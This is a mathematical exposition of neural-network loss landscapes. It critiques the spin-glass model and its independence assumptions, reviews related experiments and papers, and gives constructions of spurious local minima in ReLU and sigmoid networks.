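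This form of the Hessian also explains the most important energy in the theory. When $\Lambda$ is large, the eigenvalues of the random part fill the interval from $-R$ to $R$ with a semicircular density, where $R=2\sqrt{L(L-1)}$. The multiple of the identity comes from the sphere's curvature and equals $-Lu$, so a negative energy shifts every eigenvalue upwards. The whole interval is positive if $-Lu>R$, which means that $u$ is below $-E_\infty$, with

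$$E_\infty=\frac{R}{L}=2\sqrt{\frac{L-1}{L}}.$$

A typical critical point is a local minimum below the energy $-\Lambda E_\infty$ and a saddle above it. A typical saddle's share of negative eigenvalues rises steadily from zero at $-\Lambda E_\infty$ to about 20% halfway to energy zero, and reaches one half at energy zero.

The expected number of critical points with index $k$ and energy below $\Lambda u$ grows like $e^{\Lambda\Theta_k(u)}$, where

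$$\Theta_k(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\ln(L-1)-\dfrac{L-2}{4(L-1)}u^2-(k+1)I(u), & u\leq -E_\infty,\\[2mm] \tfrac12\ln(L-1)-\dfrac{L-2}{L}, & u\geq -E_\infty,\end{cases}$$

$$I(u)=\frac{2}{E_\infty^2}\int_u^{-E_\infty}\sqrt{z^2-E_\infty^2}\,dz .$$

The term $I(u)$ measures how unlikely it is for one eigenvalue to lie far outside the semicircle. A critical point of index $k$ with energy below $-E_\infty$ requires $k+1$ of these unlikely eigenvalues, so critical points of higher index are exponentially rarer there. For $u\geq-E_\infty$ the function is constant, because almost no further critical points of fixed index appear above this threshold. Counting critical points of every index and energy gives the larger rate $\tfrac12\ln(L-1)$.

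The number of critical points grows exponentially with $\Lambda$, not with the number of weights. A network with 1,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has $L=3$ and a billion paths, so $\Lambda=1{,}000$. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the model then has about $10^{150}$ critical points, of which only about 560,000 are local minima. For the smaller network with $\Lambda\approx46$, the exponential factor for local minima is 1.8.

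The ground state is the lowest energy on the whole sphere. Let $-E_0$ be the value of $u$ at which $\Theta_0$ crosses zero. Below $-\Lambda E_0$ the expected number of critical points shrinks exponentially, so the ground state can't be much lower than that. *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes* (Sagun, Güney and colleagues, 2014) gives $-1.657\Lambda$ for the ground state at $L=3$ and $-1.633\Lambda$ for the threshold. Solving $\Theta_0(-E_0)=0$ numerically gives the other values in the table.

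| $L$ | $E_\infty$ | $E_0$ | Gap as a share of $E_0$ | Growth rate, all critical points | Growth rate, local minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 1.4% | 0.347 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 1.732 | 1.794 | 3.5% | 0.549 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 11% | 1.099 | 0.299 |

For $L\geq3$, Auffinger and colleagues proved that critical points of any fixed index almost certainly lie in the band between $-\Lambda E_0$ and $-\Lambda E_\infty$. Within this band, critical points of index $k$ or higher almost certainly don't occur below a threshold $-\Lambda E_k$. At $L=3$, the formula gives $E_1\approx1.653$, so critical points between $-1.657\Lambda$ and $-1.653\Lambda$ are almost certainly all local minima. Saddles of index 1 appear above that, followed by saddles of index 2, and the thresholds get closer together as they approach $-1.633\Lambda$.

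The exponential counts are averages over random landscapes, so a few unusual landscapes with very many critical points could inflate them. Auffinger and colleagues couldn't rule this out in 2010. Subag reviews the later proof that this doesn't happen. For every $L\geq3$, the number of critical points below any given level inside the band, divided by its expected value, tends to 1 as $\Lambda$ grows. The ground state of these models is indeed $-\Lambda E_0$.

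### Whether to look for the global minimum

Choromanska and colleagues concluded from this geometry that gradient descent easily passes the saddles above the band, which have many directions of escape, but gets stuck near $-\Lambda E_\infty$. To go much lower, it would have to cross from one local minimum to another, first climbing to an energy where saddles are common enough to provide a path. The climb's height is proportional to $\Lambda$. At $L=3$, every route from the ground state to another minimum rises by at least $\Lambda(E_0-E_1)$, or about $0.004\Lambda$. A search that relies on random noise to make such climbs takes exponentially long, so the global minimum of a large network is out of reach.

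"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" also argues that the global minimum isn't worth seeking. The minima that gradient descent can find lie in a narrow band of loss values just above it, so they are nearly as good. A lower training loss may only mean overfitting, in which a network fits accidental features of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

The 2015 claim about where descent stops was informal, but mathematicians have since proved a closely related claim for the spin glass. Sellke (2023), in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, studied gradient descent in continuous time with a little random noise. In the limit of weak noise, and within a running time that does not depend on $\Lambda$, the process reaches $-\Lambda E_\infty$ and goes no lower. The proof that it goes no lower relies on an earlier theorem about a wide class of algorithms, those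 whose output changes only moderately when the interaction strengths change slightly. None of them gets below $-\Lambda E_\infty$ by a fixed proportion. Sellke could not prove that descent without noise reaches $-\Lambda E_\infty$ in the same time.

The argument that little is lost by stopping at the threshold weakens with depth. The threshold is within 1.5% of the ground state at $L=3$, but the gap is 11% at $L=10$ and keeps widening as $L$ grows. If the model described real networks, deeper ones would get stuck further from their best possible loss.

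### Earlier evidence from saddle points

A year before the spin-glass derivation, *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* compared trained networks with random Gaussian functions, without deriving one from the other. Bray and Dean had calculated in 2007 that the critical points of such functions lie close to a single curve, along which the share of negative Hessian eigenvalues rises with the error. Minima with a high error are exponentially rare.

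Dauphin and colleagues looked for this curve in networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They shrank images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 10×10 pixels and searched for critical points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles as well as minima. For MNIST they used a network with one hidden layer and ran 200 searches. Half started from weights the network had passed through during training, plus some noise, and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 three-layer networks for between 10 and 300 epochs and searched from there.

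The points they found lay along a rising curve on both datasets, but the Hessian spectra matched the theory less well. As predicted, the spectra shifted towards negative values as the error rose, but they weren't semicircular, and a large share of the eigenvalues were zero. The random functions don't have this many flat directions.

Those flat directions also make the search for critical points unreliable. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that Newton-type methods can stall where the gradient is nonzero but lies entirely in directions of zero curvature. One of their examples is the function $\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x$, whose only critical point is at $x=-3$. A search can instead settle at $x=\sqrt2$, where the second derivative is zero but the slope is still about 3.3.

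Frye and colleagues tested such a method on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known exactly. It found the right relation between loss and index, provided they accepted only points with a very small gradient. When they gave the same network a nonlinear activation function, no run showed the sudden fast convergence typical of Newton's method near a true critical point. The loss and index of the points where the runs ended still formed a curve that closely resembled the one Dauphin and colleagues published in 2014. Dauphin and colleagues had not reported how small a gradient they required, so their curve may describe points where the search stalled instead of saddles.

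### The 2015 experiments

Choromanska and colleagues compared simulated spin glasses with real networks. Their spin glasses had $\Lambda$ from 25 to 500, and they ran stochastic gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each size. With small $\Lambda$, many runs ended in poor minima at widely scattered energies. As $\Lambda$ grew, the final energies divided by $\Lambda$ concentrated around $-E_\infty$. Sagun and colleagues had already found the same pattern at $L=3$ with 5,000 runs of ordinary gradient descent per size. In high dimensions, their runs ended at energies in a narrow band just above $-1.633\Lambda$.

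For the networks, Choromanska and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 10×10 pixels and trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths: 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 hidden units. Each network had one hidden layer, started from its own random weights and trained for 200 epochs. The distribution of final losses again narrowed as the networks grew. Runs that ended with an unusually high loss were a problem at 25 hidden units and became rarer at larger widths.

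Two choices make the spin-glass and network histograms less comparable. The spin-glass theory describes the loss being minimised, but the network histograms show the loss on test images. The scale for the spin glasses comes from theory, but for the networks Choromanska and colleagues fitted a curve to the average loss at each width and divided the losses by it. This lines up the centres of the distributions whether or not the theory is correct, so only their narrowing is evidence for the theory.

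To check that training had ended at low-index points, they computed the Hessian at each solution for networks of 10 to 100 hidden units, counting eigenvalues below 0.001 in absolute value as zero. Every solution was a minimum or had only around 1% negative eigenvalues. A network with 25 hidden units has at least 2,500 weights, so 1% means at least 25 directions in which the loss curves downwards. The layers in the theory are for critical points whose index, such as 0, 1 or 2, stays fixed as $\Lambda$ grows. A critical point of a spin glass with a constant 1% of negative eigenvalues would lie slightly above the band. In a separate comparison on part of MNIST, stochastic gradient descent did at least as well as simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients and so has no particular tendency to stop at saddles.

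They also measured how well the training loss predicts the test loss among networks of the same width:

| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of training and test loss | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Choromanska and colleagues take the decline as further evidence that searching for the lowest training loss is of little use. It does suggest that the search helps less in wide networks. But we should expect some decline whenever the training losses move closer together, because the remaining differences are small compared with the other causes of variation in the test loss. The correlation is also positive at every width, so networks with a lower training loss still tended to have a lower test loss. The table therefore shows no sign of the overfitting that Choromanska and colleagues warn about.

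### One hidden layer is the exceptional case

The networks in the 2015 experiments had $L=2$, and at that depth the spin glass has none of the structure that was supposed to explain the histograms. The Hamiltonian is then a quadratic form, the energy $w^\top Mw$ of a random symmetric matrix $M$. Its critical points on the sphere are the eigenvectors of $M$, each counted twice because $w$ and $-w$ have the same energy, so there are $2\Lambda$ of them. Auffinger and colleagues point out that this matches their formula, in which $\Theta$ is never positive and the number of critical points therefore doesn't grow exponentially. The only local minima are the two copies of the lowest eigenvector, and both are global. In the table of thresholds, $E_0$ and $E_\infty$ coincide, so the band between them has no width.

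Gradient descent on this landscape reaches the global minimum from almost every starting point. Repeating the experiment with many random matrices would still produce histograms that narrow as $\Lambda$ grows, because the lowest eigenvalue of a large random matrix varies very little from one matrix to the next. Narrowing is therefore compatible both with a landscape full of similar minima and with one that has no spurious minima. The rising curve of Dauphin and colleagues is also compatible with both, because at $L=2$ the index of an eigenvector is its place in the order of eigenvalues, so the index rises with the energy here too.

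The similar histograms thus don't confirm the proposed mechanism. The derivation by Choromanska and colleagues predicts no exponentially large family of local minima for the networks they trained. If those networks did have many distinct minima, something the model leaves out must have produced them.

Sagun and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers, where $L=3$. They trained a "teacher" network on half of the MNIST training set, used its output probabilities to relabel the other half, and trained "student" networks on the new labels. A student at least as large as the teacher can copy it exactly, which, according to the paper, brings the training cost to zero, but gradient descent never reached zero. From the smallest students to the largest, the final cost fell only from 0.0183 to 0.0168, and Sagun and colleagues conjectured that it was approaching a floor like the spin glass's.

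The common floor for all large students may have a simpler explanation. Sagun and colleagues trained the teacher with the cross-entropy loss, and if they used the same loss for the students without correction, the students could never have reached zero. Cross-entropy measured against uncertain labels is lowest when the student reproduces the probabilities exactly, and that minimum equals the average uncertainty of the labels, which is above zero. Large students would therefore all level off at the same value. Sagun and colleagues also called the two systems "not mathematically analogous", because the spins and the weights are connected in different ways, and suggested that both might be cases of some more general phenomenon.

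Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) made a more direct comparison in *Comparing Dynamics*. They trained four kinds of network, from one with a single very wide hidden layer to ResNet18, and tracked the loss and the movement of the weights long after the networks had fitted all their training examples. They then compared these networks with the spin glass with $L=3$. Both systems slow down as they descend, apparently because more and more directions become flat, and neither seems to cross barriers. But the networks reached the lowest possible loss, while the spin glass stays trapped in high, wide minima. With as many variables as these networks have weights, the spin glass would need an exponentially long time to reach the bottom. Only networks with too few weights for their data behaved like a typical glass.

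Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, found the same division in ReLU networks with six hidden layers, for which $L=7$ and the model predicts exponentially many minima. When they trained on 60,000 MNIST images, the final loss fell from about $10^{-2}$ to about $10^{-10}$ once a network had more than roughly 11,000 weights, although some runs of the larger networks did not reach the lower loss. The drop disappeared when they added a penalty on the size of the weights. This may be relevant to the spin glass because its sphere also restricts the weights, and such a restriction can make a solvable set of equations unsolvable.

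Ordinary training often reaches the global minimum in networks with enough weights, although the spin-glass argument implied that it could not. Reaching that minimum also seems to do less harm than the argument predicts. Kerr Winter and Janssen call it highly counter-intuitive that modern networks work so well in this regime without overfitting.

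## Averaging over random gates, and what the independence assumptions remove

The spin-glass derivation makes seven assumptions at once, so it is hard to tell which of them its conclusions depend on. Soon after publishing it, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous asked in *Open Problem* (2015) which assumptions theorists could drop. They thought the experiments pointed to a real connection between networks and spin glasses. Kawaguchi (2016) partly answered the question by keeping two of the seven assumptions, which produced a deep linear network.

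### The seven assumptions

Each assumption has a label. The letter u marks the two that Choromanska and colleagues themselves considered unrealistic.

| Label | Assumption | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A1p | Every path has the same probability $\rho$ of being open | Differences between busy and rarely active parts of the network |
| A2p | The input on each path is a standard Gaussian variable | The actual data |
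| A3p | A few distinct weight values can stand in for all the weights | Most of the separate weights |
| A4p | The distinct weights occur evenly across the connections | The distinction between layers |
| A5u | Whether a path is open is independent of the inputs, the weights and the other paths | Gates that respond to data |
| A6u | Different paths have independent inputs | Shared inputs |
| A7p | The squared weights have a fixed sum | Changes in the overall size of the weights |

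*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extends the spin-glass model to networks whose connections can skip layers. It describes such assumptions as "made for the sake of analysis" and says they do not hold.

The symmetry of the random path inputs also removes the target, which the table does not list. A training set with correct labels and one with random labels therefore have statistically identical landscapes.

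The number of examples also has no effect on the shape of the loss landscape. If $m$ examples each contribute a loss of this kind, their random coefficients add up to Gaussians with variance $m$, and the total is the original spin glass multiplied by $\sqrt m$. In the experiments of Baity-Jesi and colleagues, however, a network behaved like a typical glass only when it had too few weights for its data.

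### Keeping only the random gates

Kawaguchi keeps only the parts of A1p and A5u that concern the gates. Here $Z$ denotes the coin flips that open and close the paths, and $\hat Y$ is the network's output, including a normalising constant $q$. As in the spin-glass derivation, averaging over the flips replaces each one with $\rho$, so $\mathbb{E}_Z[\hat Y]$ is $q\rho$ times the path sum with every gate open. If $q=1/\rho$, the constants cancel and $\mathbb{E}_Z[\hat Y]$ equals the deep linear network's output, $W_L\cdots W_1x$.

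Kawaguchi then uses the squared error of this average output, $\tfrac12\|\mathbb{E}_Z[\hat Y]-Y\|_F^2$, as the surrogate loss, where $Y$ is now the matrix of targets. This is the loss of a deep linear network, so his theorem about linear networks applies directly. Under the same conditions on the data, every local minimum is global, and bad saddles exist for $L\geq3$. The result covers real training sets of any size and networks with several outputs, whereas the spin-glass theorem concerns the loss on one random example and a single output.

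The calculation works under a weaker assumption than A5u. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other, so the coin flips on different paths need not be independent. For instance, there could be one flip per unit instead of one per path, so that closing a unit closes every path through it, as in a real network. The calculation does require that the gates not depend on the inputs or the weights.

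Kawaguchi describes his model as strictly more general than the one in the spin-glass paper. But his model's loss landscape has no spurious minima, and the spin glass with $L\geq3$ has exponentially many. The random gates can't explain the difference, because in both models they average out to a constant. The two models use different losses, and the spin-glass model has five further assumptions.

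Among those, A6u has a particularly large effect. In a real network, all paths that begin with the same first-layer weight carry the same input. Suppose we impose a version of this on the spin glass, so that the input on a path depends only on the first weight along it. The random polynomial then factorises:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(L-1)/2}}\Big(\sum_i x_iw_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^{L-1}.$$

The energy's gradient is a combination of the vector of inputs and the vector of ones. At a critical point on the sphere with nonzero energy, $w$ must be parallel to the gradient, so it lies in the plane of those two vectors. That plane cuts the sphere in a circle, on which the energy has at most $2L$ stationary points. For $L=3$, there are therefore at most six such critical points however large $\Lambda$ becomes. With independent inputs the number grows like $e^{0.347\Lambda}$, so the spin glass has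 many critical points only because every path is given its own input.

The referees disagreed about the value of Kawaguchi's corollary. In the published reviews from the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016), one referee found it "a bit misleading" to claim a result about nonlinear networks under assumptions that make the network linear, and suggested removing the section. Another thought the remaining assumption implausible but valued the paper for improving on the earlier result and for discussing the implausibility carefully. The first referee is right about the mathematics, since under these assumptions the network's loss function is identical to that of a linear network. Kawaguchi writes that the theory does not yet apply directly in practice and that future work should discard the two remaining assumptions.

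### The variance that the average leaves out

The error of an average output is generally smaller than the average error. For a single output with target $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\tfrac12(\hat Y-y)^2\big]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_Z[\hat Y]-y\big)^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_Z(\hat Y).$$

The surrogate keeps only the first term on the right. An earlier version of Kawaguchi's paper stated the theorem for the full expected loss too, but the argument that reduces the network to a linear one doesn't cover the variance.

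The simplest case is a single path with $\rho=\tfrac12$, $x=y=1$ and $q=2$. Let $u$ be the product of the weights along the path. The output is $2u$ when the path is open and 0 when it is closed, so the average output is $u$ and the surrogate loss is $\tfrac12(u-1)^2$, with its minimum of 0 at $u=1$. The true expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[\tfrac12(2u-1)^2+\tfrac12\big]=\tfrac12\big[(u-1)^2+u^2\big],$$

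which has its minimum of $\tfrac14$ at $u=\tfrac12$. At $u=1$, the surrogate's optimum, the true expected loss is $\tfrac12$, no better than with a weight of zero.

For a single path, the discrepancy grows with depth. If the path crosses four hidden units and each is open with probability $\tfrac12$, then $\rho=\tfrac1{16}$. At $u=1$ the expected loss is 7.5, because the output must be 16 when the path is open for the average output to be 1. The lowest achievable expected loss is about 0.47, at $u=\tfrac1{16}$.

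With many paths, the random errors can partly cancel. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden layers of 100 units. Every gate is open half the time, and all 10,000 paths contribute equally to an average output of $u$. If each path switches on and off independently, the variance of the output is $0.0003u^2$. If each unit does so instead, which is closer to a real network, the variance is about $0.02u^2$. Both are small, so leaving out the variance may do little harm in a wide network where no small group of paths dominates.

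When paths through the same unit partly cancel, a separate flip for each path can make the output vary more than a flip for each unit. In the six-weight example, the four paths contribute $6$, $-3$, $-2$ and $6$ on the input $(1,1)$. With $\rho=\tfrac12$ and $q=2$, the average output is 7, and its standard deviation is about 9.2 with a flip for each path and 5 with a flip for each unit.

Engineers do train networks with random gates when they use dropout, which switches units off at random. Dropout minimises the expected loss, including the variance, so even here the surrogate differs from the function being minimised.

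### What a gate loses by ignoring its input

Making the network wider can shrink the variance, but it can't restore a gate's response to its input. Take two training examples, $x=1$ with target 1 and $x=-1$ with target 0. A single ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,1)=1$ and $\max(0,-1)=0$, so its loss is 0. A linear network without biases computes $ax$, and its loss is $\tfrac12[(a-1)^2+a^2]$. The minimum is $\tfrac14$, at $a=\tfrac12$, and adding layers or units doesn't lower it.

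In this case, the ReLU gate is open on the example whose target is 1 and closed on the one whose target is 0. The coin-flip model also opens the gate on half of the examples on average, but it discards the correspondence between gate and target.

Adding a bias would let the linear network fit these two points, but only because there are two. If we add a third example at $x=0$ with target 0, the best linear fit with a bias has a loss of $\tfrac1{12}$, while the ReLU unit still has a loss of 0.

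The two-point data satisfy all of Kawaguchi's conditions, so his corollary guarantees that every local minimum of the surrogate is global, with a loss of $\tfrac14$. This is the loss of the best linear fit, and the ReLU network can reach a lower one.

The surrogate also lacks a spurious local minimum that the real network has. When the ReLU network $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ starts with $w_1<0$ and $w_2=0$, its gate is open only on the example whose target is 0. After any small change to the weights, the loss is $\tfrac12(1+w_1^2w_2^2)\geq\tfrac12$, so the starting point is such a minimum. Kawaguchi concludes from the linear theorem that bad local minima in a deep network can arise only from adding the nonlinear activation.

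### Extending the spin glass beyond ReLU

In separate work, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) kept the spin-glass approach and examined whether it depends on the ReLU. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, they argue that Gaussian and independence assumptions are common in the analysis of complicated systems, but that a theory that works only for ReLU networks would be very worrying. Networks with other activation functions also train well, so any relevant conclusion should hold for them too.

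Their derivation approximates the activation function by finitely many straight pieces $\alpha_ix+\beta_i$. A ReLU has two pieces, with slopes 0 and 1. HardTanh, which limits its input to the range from $-1$ to 1, has three. Instead of a coin flip, a random variable with several possible values determines which piece each unit uses, independently of the data. The slopes multiply along a path as the gates did. The constants $\beta_i$ act like extra inputs at the hidden units, where they start new paths.

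After the same steps as before, and apart from scaling, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_L=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_L}w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_L}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\rho'_\ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda}w_i\Big)^{L-\ell}.$$

The first term is the spin glass. The second is deterministic, and only its coefficients $\rho'_\ell$ depend on the activation function. For a ReLU, the constants $\beta_i$ are zero, so the second term vanishes.

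The extra term rules out the original method of counting critical points, so Baskerville and colleagues use supersymmetric methods, a technique from physics for averaging determinants of random matrices. The exponential growth rates are exactly those of the ReLU model, and the activation function affects only the more precise count. The critical points still form layers, but with a slightly weaker bound on the index. Between the thresholds $-\Lambda E_k$ and $-\Lambda E_{k+1}$ the index is at most $k+2$, rather than $k$ as in the ReLU model.

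Baskerville and colleagues see this as a strength because it shows that the 2015 derivation doesn't depend specifically on the ReLU, and as a weakness because the theory barely reflects the choice of activation function, which can matter a great deal in training.

They write about nonlinear activation functions, but their derivation works even for the identity function, which has one straight piece. The assumption about random gates is then trivially true, because there is only one piece to choose. The derivation still gives the same spin glass, with exponentially many local minima for $L\geq3$.

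They also extend the argument to the cross-entropy loss, for which Laurent and von Brecht proved that a deep linear network with wide enough layers has no spurious minima. The other assumptions are therefore enough to create minima that the original network doesn't have. The restriction to a sphere can't fully explain these minima, because the factorised polynomial above has the same restriction and only a few critical points with nonzero energy.

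### Whether real gates look like coin flips

Baskerville and colleagues consider random gates perhaps the least palatable of the assumptions, and they looked for ways to test it. If every gate opened independently with the same probability, each unit would be open on about the same share of the examples, and each example would open about the same share of the units. With 10,000 examples, the shares for different units would have a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

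They measured both shares in a fully connected network with five layers and in a small convolutional network, before and after training on MNIST to at least 97% test accuracy. As inputs they used MNIST digits and 10,000 vectors of Gaussian noise. The results for ReLU networks were mixed:

- **Share of units open, compared across examples.** The variation was small in every case but one, a fully connected network trained on MNIST and then given noise. This case has the least practical relevance.
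- **Share of examples on which a unit is open, compared across units.** The shares clustered fairly tightly only in the untrained fully connected network with noise as input. In all the other cases the variation was "undeniably large".

HardTanh networks also departed from the assumption. For one of HardTanh's linear pieces, the variation across units was low with random weights but not after training. Baskerville and colleagues conclude that their assumption is no stronger than the one in the 2015 paper, but that both clearly fail in some realistic cases.

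Even a good result on this test would be weak evidence for independence, because the test measures only how often gates open. The ReLU unit in the two-point example is open exactly half the time, yet its input fully determines whether it is open. In an untrained network, symmetry alone can produce the small variation across examples. The weights into a unit are as likely to be positive as negative, so if the biases are small, any given example opens about half of the gates in a wide layer. The failures are more informative, because a large spread across units contradicts the assumption that all gates have the same probability of being open, regardless of what the gates depend on.

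### The argument from agreement with simulations

Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that real networks contain strong dependencies, but replied to such objections that the simulated spin glasses and the trained networks still behaved very similarly. They also noted that statistical learning theory relies heavily on independence, even for much simpler models.

The comparison with learning theory is not very persuasive. Learning theory usually assumes that training examples are independent, and careful sampling can make this nearly true. But two paths that start at the same place have the same input, so their inputs have a correlation of 1 in every network and on every dataset.

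The agreement is some evidence for the theory, because a theory with false assumptions can still make correct predictions. Baskerville and colleagues note that physicists have long learned about real systems from quite unrealistic models. This works when the conclusion doesn't depend on the details that the model gets wrong, but the number of minima does depend on them here, as the effect of shared inputs shows. The similarity between the histograms was also too general to reveal a difference in the number of minima, since the histograms narrow even at $L=2$, where the spin glass has no spurious minima.

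The spin-glass model's more specific predictions are less accurate. Baskerville and colleagues cite measurements of trained networks in which the Hessian has several very large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, unlike the semicircle distribution of eigenvalues in the spin glass. They add that even an accurate description of the average landscape might be irrelevant to gradient descent, which runs for far less than exponential time.

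### From spin glasses to random-matrix universality

The later chapters of Baskerville's 2023 thesis, which includes this work, use randomness less ambitiously. They start from a property measured in real networks, the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues, and no longer derive the Hessian's distribution from a simplified network.

For a large symmetric matrix of Gaussian entries, the distance $s$ between neighbouring eigenvalues, in units of the average distance nearby, approximately follows the density

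$$p(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Only about 0.8% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for points placed independently. The same local pattern appears in many kinds of random matrix whose overall eigenvalue distributions look nothing like a semicircle, and mathematicians call this universality.

Baskerville's thesis reports finding local universality in the Hessians of real networks, including networks for tasks other than image classification. It then uses local universality as a modelling assumption to derive results about Hessians, including how the outlying eigenvalues behave when the Hessian is computed from a small batch of examples.

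This assumption has much better experimental support than A5u or A6u, and it does not require a semicircle. But we can infer little from the spacings alone about whether training will succeed, because adding a multiple of the identity to a Hessian can turn a saddle into a minimum without changing the gaps between its eigenvalues.

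## Local minima that return with the real activation, and proofs that keep it

Kawaguchi concluded from the linear theorem that spurious local minima can come only from the activation function, which left open whether they do. Yun and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the training loss has infinitely many spurious local minima on almost any dataset that a linear model cannot fit.

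### The linear fit as a trap

The theorem covers every activation function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero,

$$h(z)=\begin{cases}s_+z, & z\geq0,\\ s_-z, & z<0,\end{cases}\qquad s_+>0,\quad s_-\geq0,\quad s_+\neq s_- .$$

The ReLU is one of these, and the leaky ReLU replaces its slope of 0 with a small positive one. The result assumes that the network has biases, a single output and at least two hidden units, that no two examples share the same input, and that no linear function plus a constant fits the targets exactly. The network then has a spurious local minimum with the same squared error as the best linear fit.

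Three examples are enough to show the construction. Let the inputs be $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with targets $0$, $0$ and $1$. The best linear fit is $\tfrac12x+\tfrac13$, which predicts $-\tfrac16$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac56$ and has a loss of $\tfrac1{12}$. A single ReLU unit that computes $\max(0,x)$ fits all three examples exactly.

Yun and colleagues reproduce the linear fit in the ReLU network by making every hidden unit's input positive. Here one hidden unit receives $\tfrac12x+\tfrac43$, which is $\tfrac56$, $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac{11}6$ on the three examples, so the ReLU leaves all three values unchanged. An output bias of $-1$ then makes the output equal to the linear fit, $\tfrac12x+\tfrac13$. Any other hidden units receive a constant input of 1 and have an output weight of 0.

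Every hidden input is at least $\tfrac56$, so a small enough change to the weights leaves every gate open. While the gates stay open, the network can only compute a linear function plus a constant, and no such function has a loss below $\tfrac1{12}$. The point is therefore a local minimum, and it is spurious because $\max(0,x)$ fits exactly. Rescaling the weights and bias around the hidden unit without changing the output gives infinitely many minima of the same kind.

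For a general dataset the proof has to construct a better point. It sorts the examples by their linear predictions and looks for a place to split them where the errors on each side don't add up to zero. The linear fit is then too high in total on one side and too low by the same amount on the other, and two hidden units can shift the two groups of predictions in opposite directions. In the example, the predictions at $-1$ and $0$ are too high by $\tfrac16$ in total and the prediction at $1$ is too low by $\tfrac16$. Lowering the first two by $\gamma$ and raising the third by $\gamma$ gives a loss of

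$$\tfrac1{12}-\tfrac13\gamma+\tfrac32\gamma^2,$$

which is about 0.065 at $\gamma=\tfrac19$. (Datasets without a suitable split are rarer and need a longer argument.)

The theorem holds however slight the bend, for instance with slopes of 1 and 1.01. This may seem hard to square with the linear theorems, which say that every local minimum is global when both slopes are 1. But the bend leaves the old minimum where it was and lowers the best achievable loss. Two units with slopes 1 and 1.01 can reproduce the ReLU as

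$$\max(0,x)\approx50.25\,h(x)+49.75\,h(-x),$$

and the match is exact if we don't round the coefficients. The lowest loss in the example therefore drops from $\tfrac1{12}$ to 0 as soon as there is any bend at all. A slighter bend needs larger output weights, so the better solutions lie further away.

These minima exist at every width, even in networks with more hidden units than examples. Luca Venturi and colleagues had proved that such wide networks have no spurious valleys, so from any point there is a path to the lowest losses along which the loss never rises. Yun and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible because the minima are flat. A spare hidden unit with an output weight of 0 can change its incoming weight and bias without affecting the loss. Once it computes $\max(0,x)$, raising its output weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent doesn't find this path because the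 gradient is zero at the minimum where the path starts.

The construction doesn't carry over to curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, because they are not exactly linear anywhere. For these functions, Yun and colleagues give a single counterexample, which has two hidden units, inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and targets $0$, $0$ and $1$. With the sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, the network has a local minimum where its loss is $\tfrac13$, the same as the linear fit's, although other weights give zero loss.

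### Minima with other causes

Two years earlier, in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) built small datasets whose minima are not copies of the linear fit. In the simplest, a single ReLU unit with an output bias has to fit the points $(5,2)$, $(4,1)$, $(3,0)$, $(1,-3)$ and $(-1,3)$. The function $\max(0,x-3)$ fits the first three exactly and outputs 0 on the other two, where the errors balance. It is a local minimum with a sum of squared errors of 18. The function $\max(0,-7x-4)$ fits the point at $-1$ and has a lower sum of 14, but its slope has the opposite sign, and small changes can't turn the first function into the second without raising the loss.

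With more units, a minimum can arise because the units are in the wrong places. Another dataset has three points on the left, $(-1,3)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,-1)$, and three on the right, $(10,-3)$, $(11,-4)$ and $(12,-6)$. Neither group lies on a straight line, and the network has three hidden units. In one local minimum, two units fit the left group exactly and the third fits a straight line to the right group, for a sum of squared errors of $\tfrac16$. In another minimum, two units are on the right and one is on the left, and the sum is $\tfrac23$. Moving a unit from one group to the other would first worsen the fit to the group it leaves.

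Finding such a minimum for sigmoid units was harder. Świrszcz and colleagues report that researchers disagreed about whether one with finite weights could exist. To find one, Świrszcz's group fixed the weights and ran gradient descent on the positions of the data points until the gradient with respect to the weights vanished. On one of the resulting datasets, which has ten points, a network with two hidden units classifies 40% of the points correctly at the local minimum and 80% with other weights.

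They also proved that almost any regression dataset gives a ReLU network a spurious minimum at which every unit in some layer is closed on every example. The network then outputs a constant, which at the minimum is the average target. No gradient passes through the closed gates, so training can't reopen them. If the first hidden layer has at least three units, a better solution exists, because three ReLU units can form a narrow bump that corrects the output at one input.

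### A guarantee for noisy leaky units

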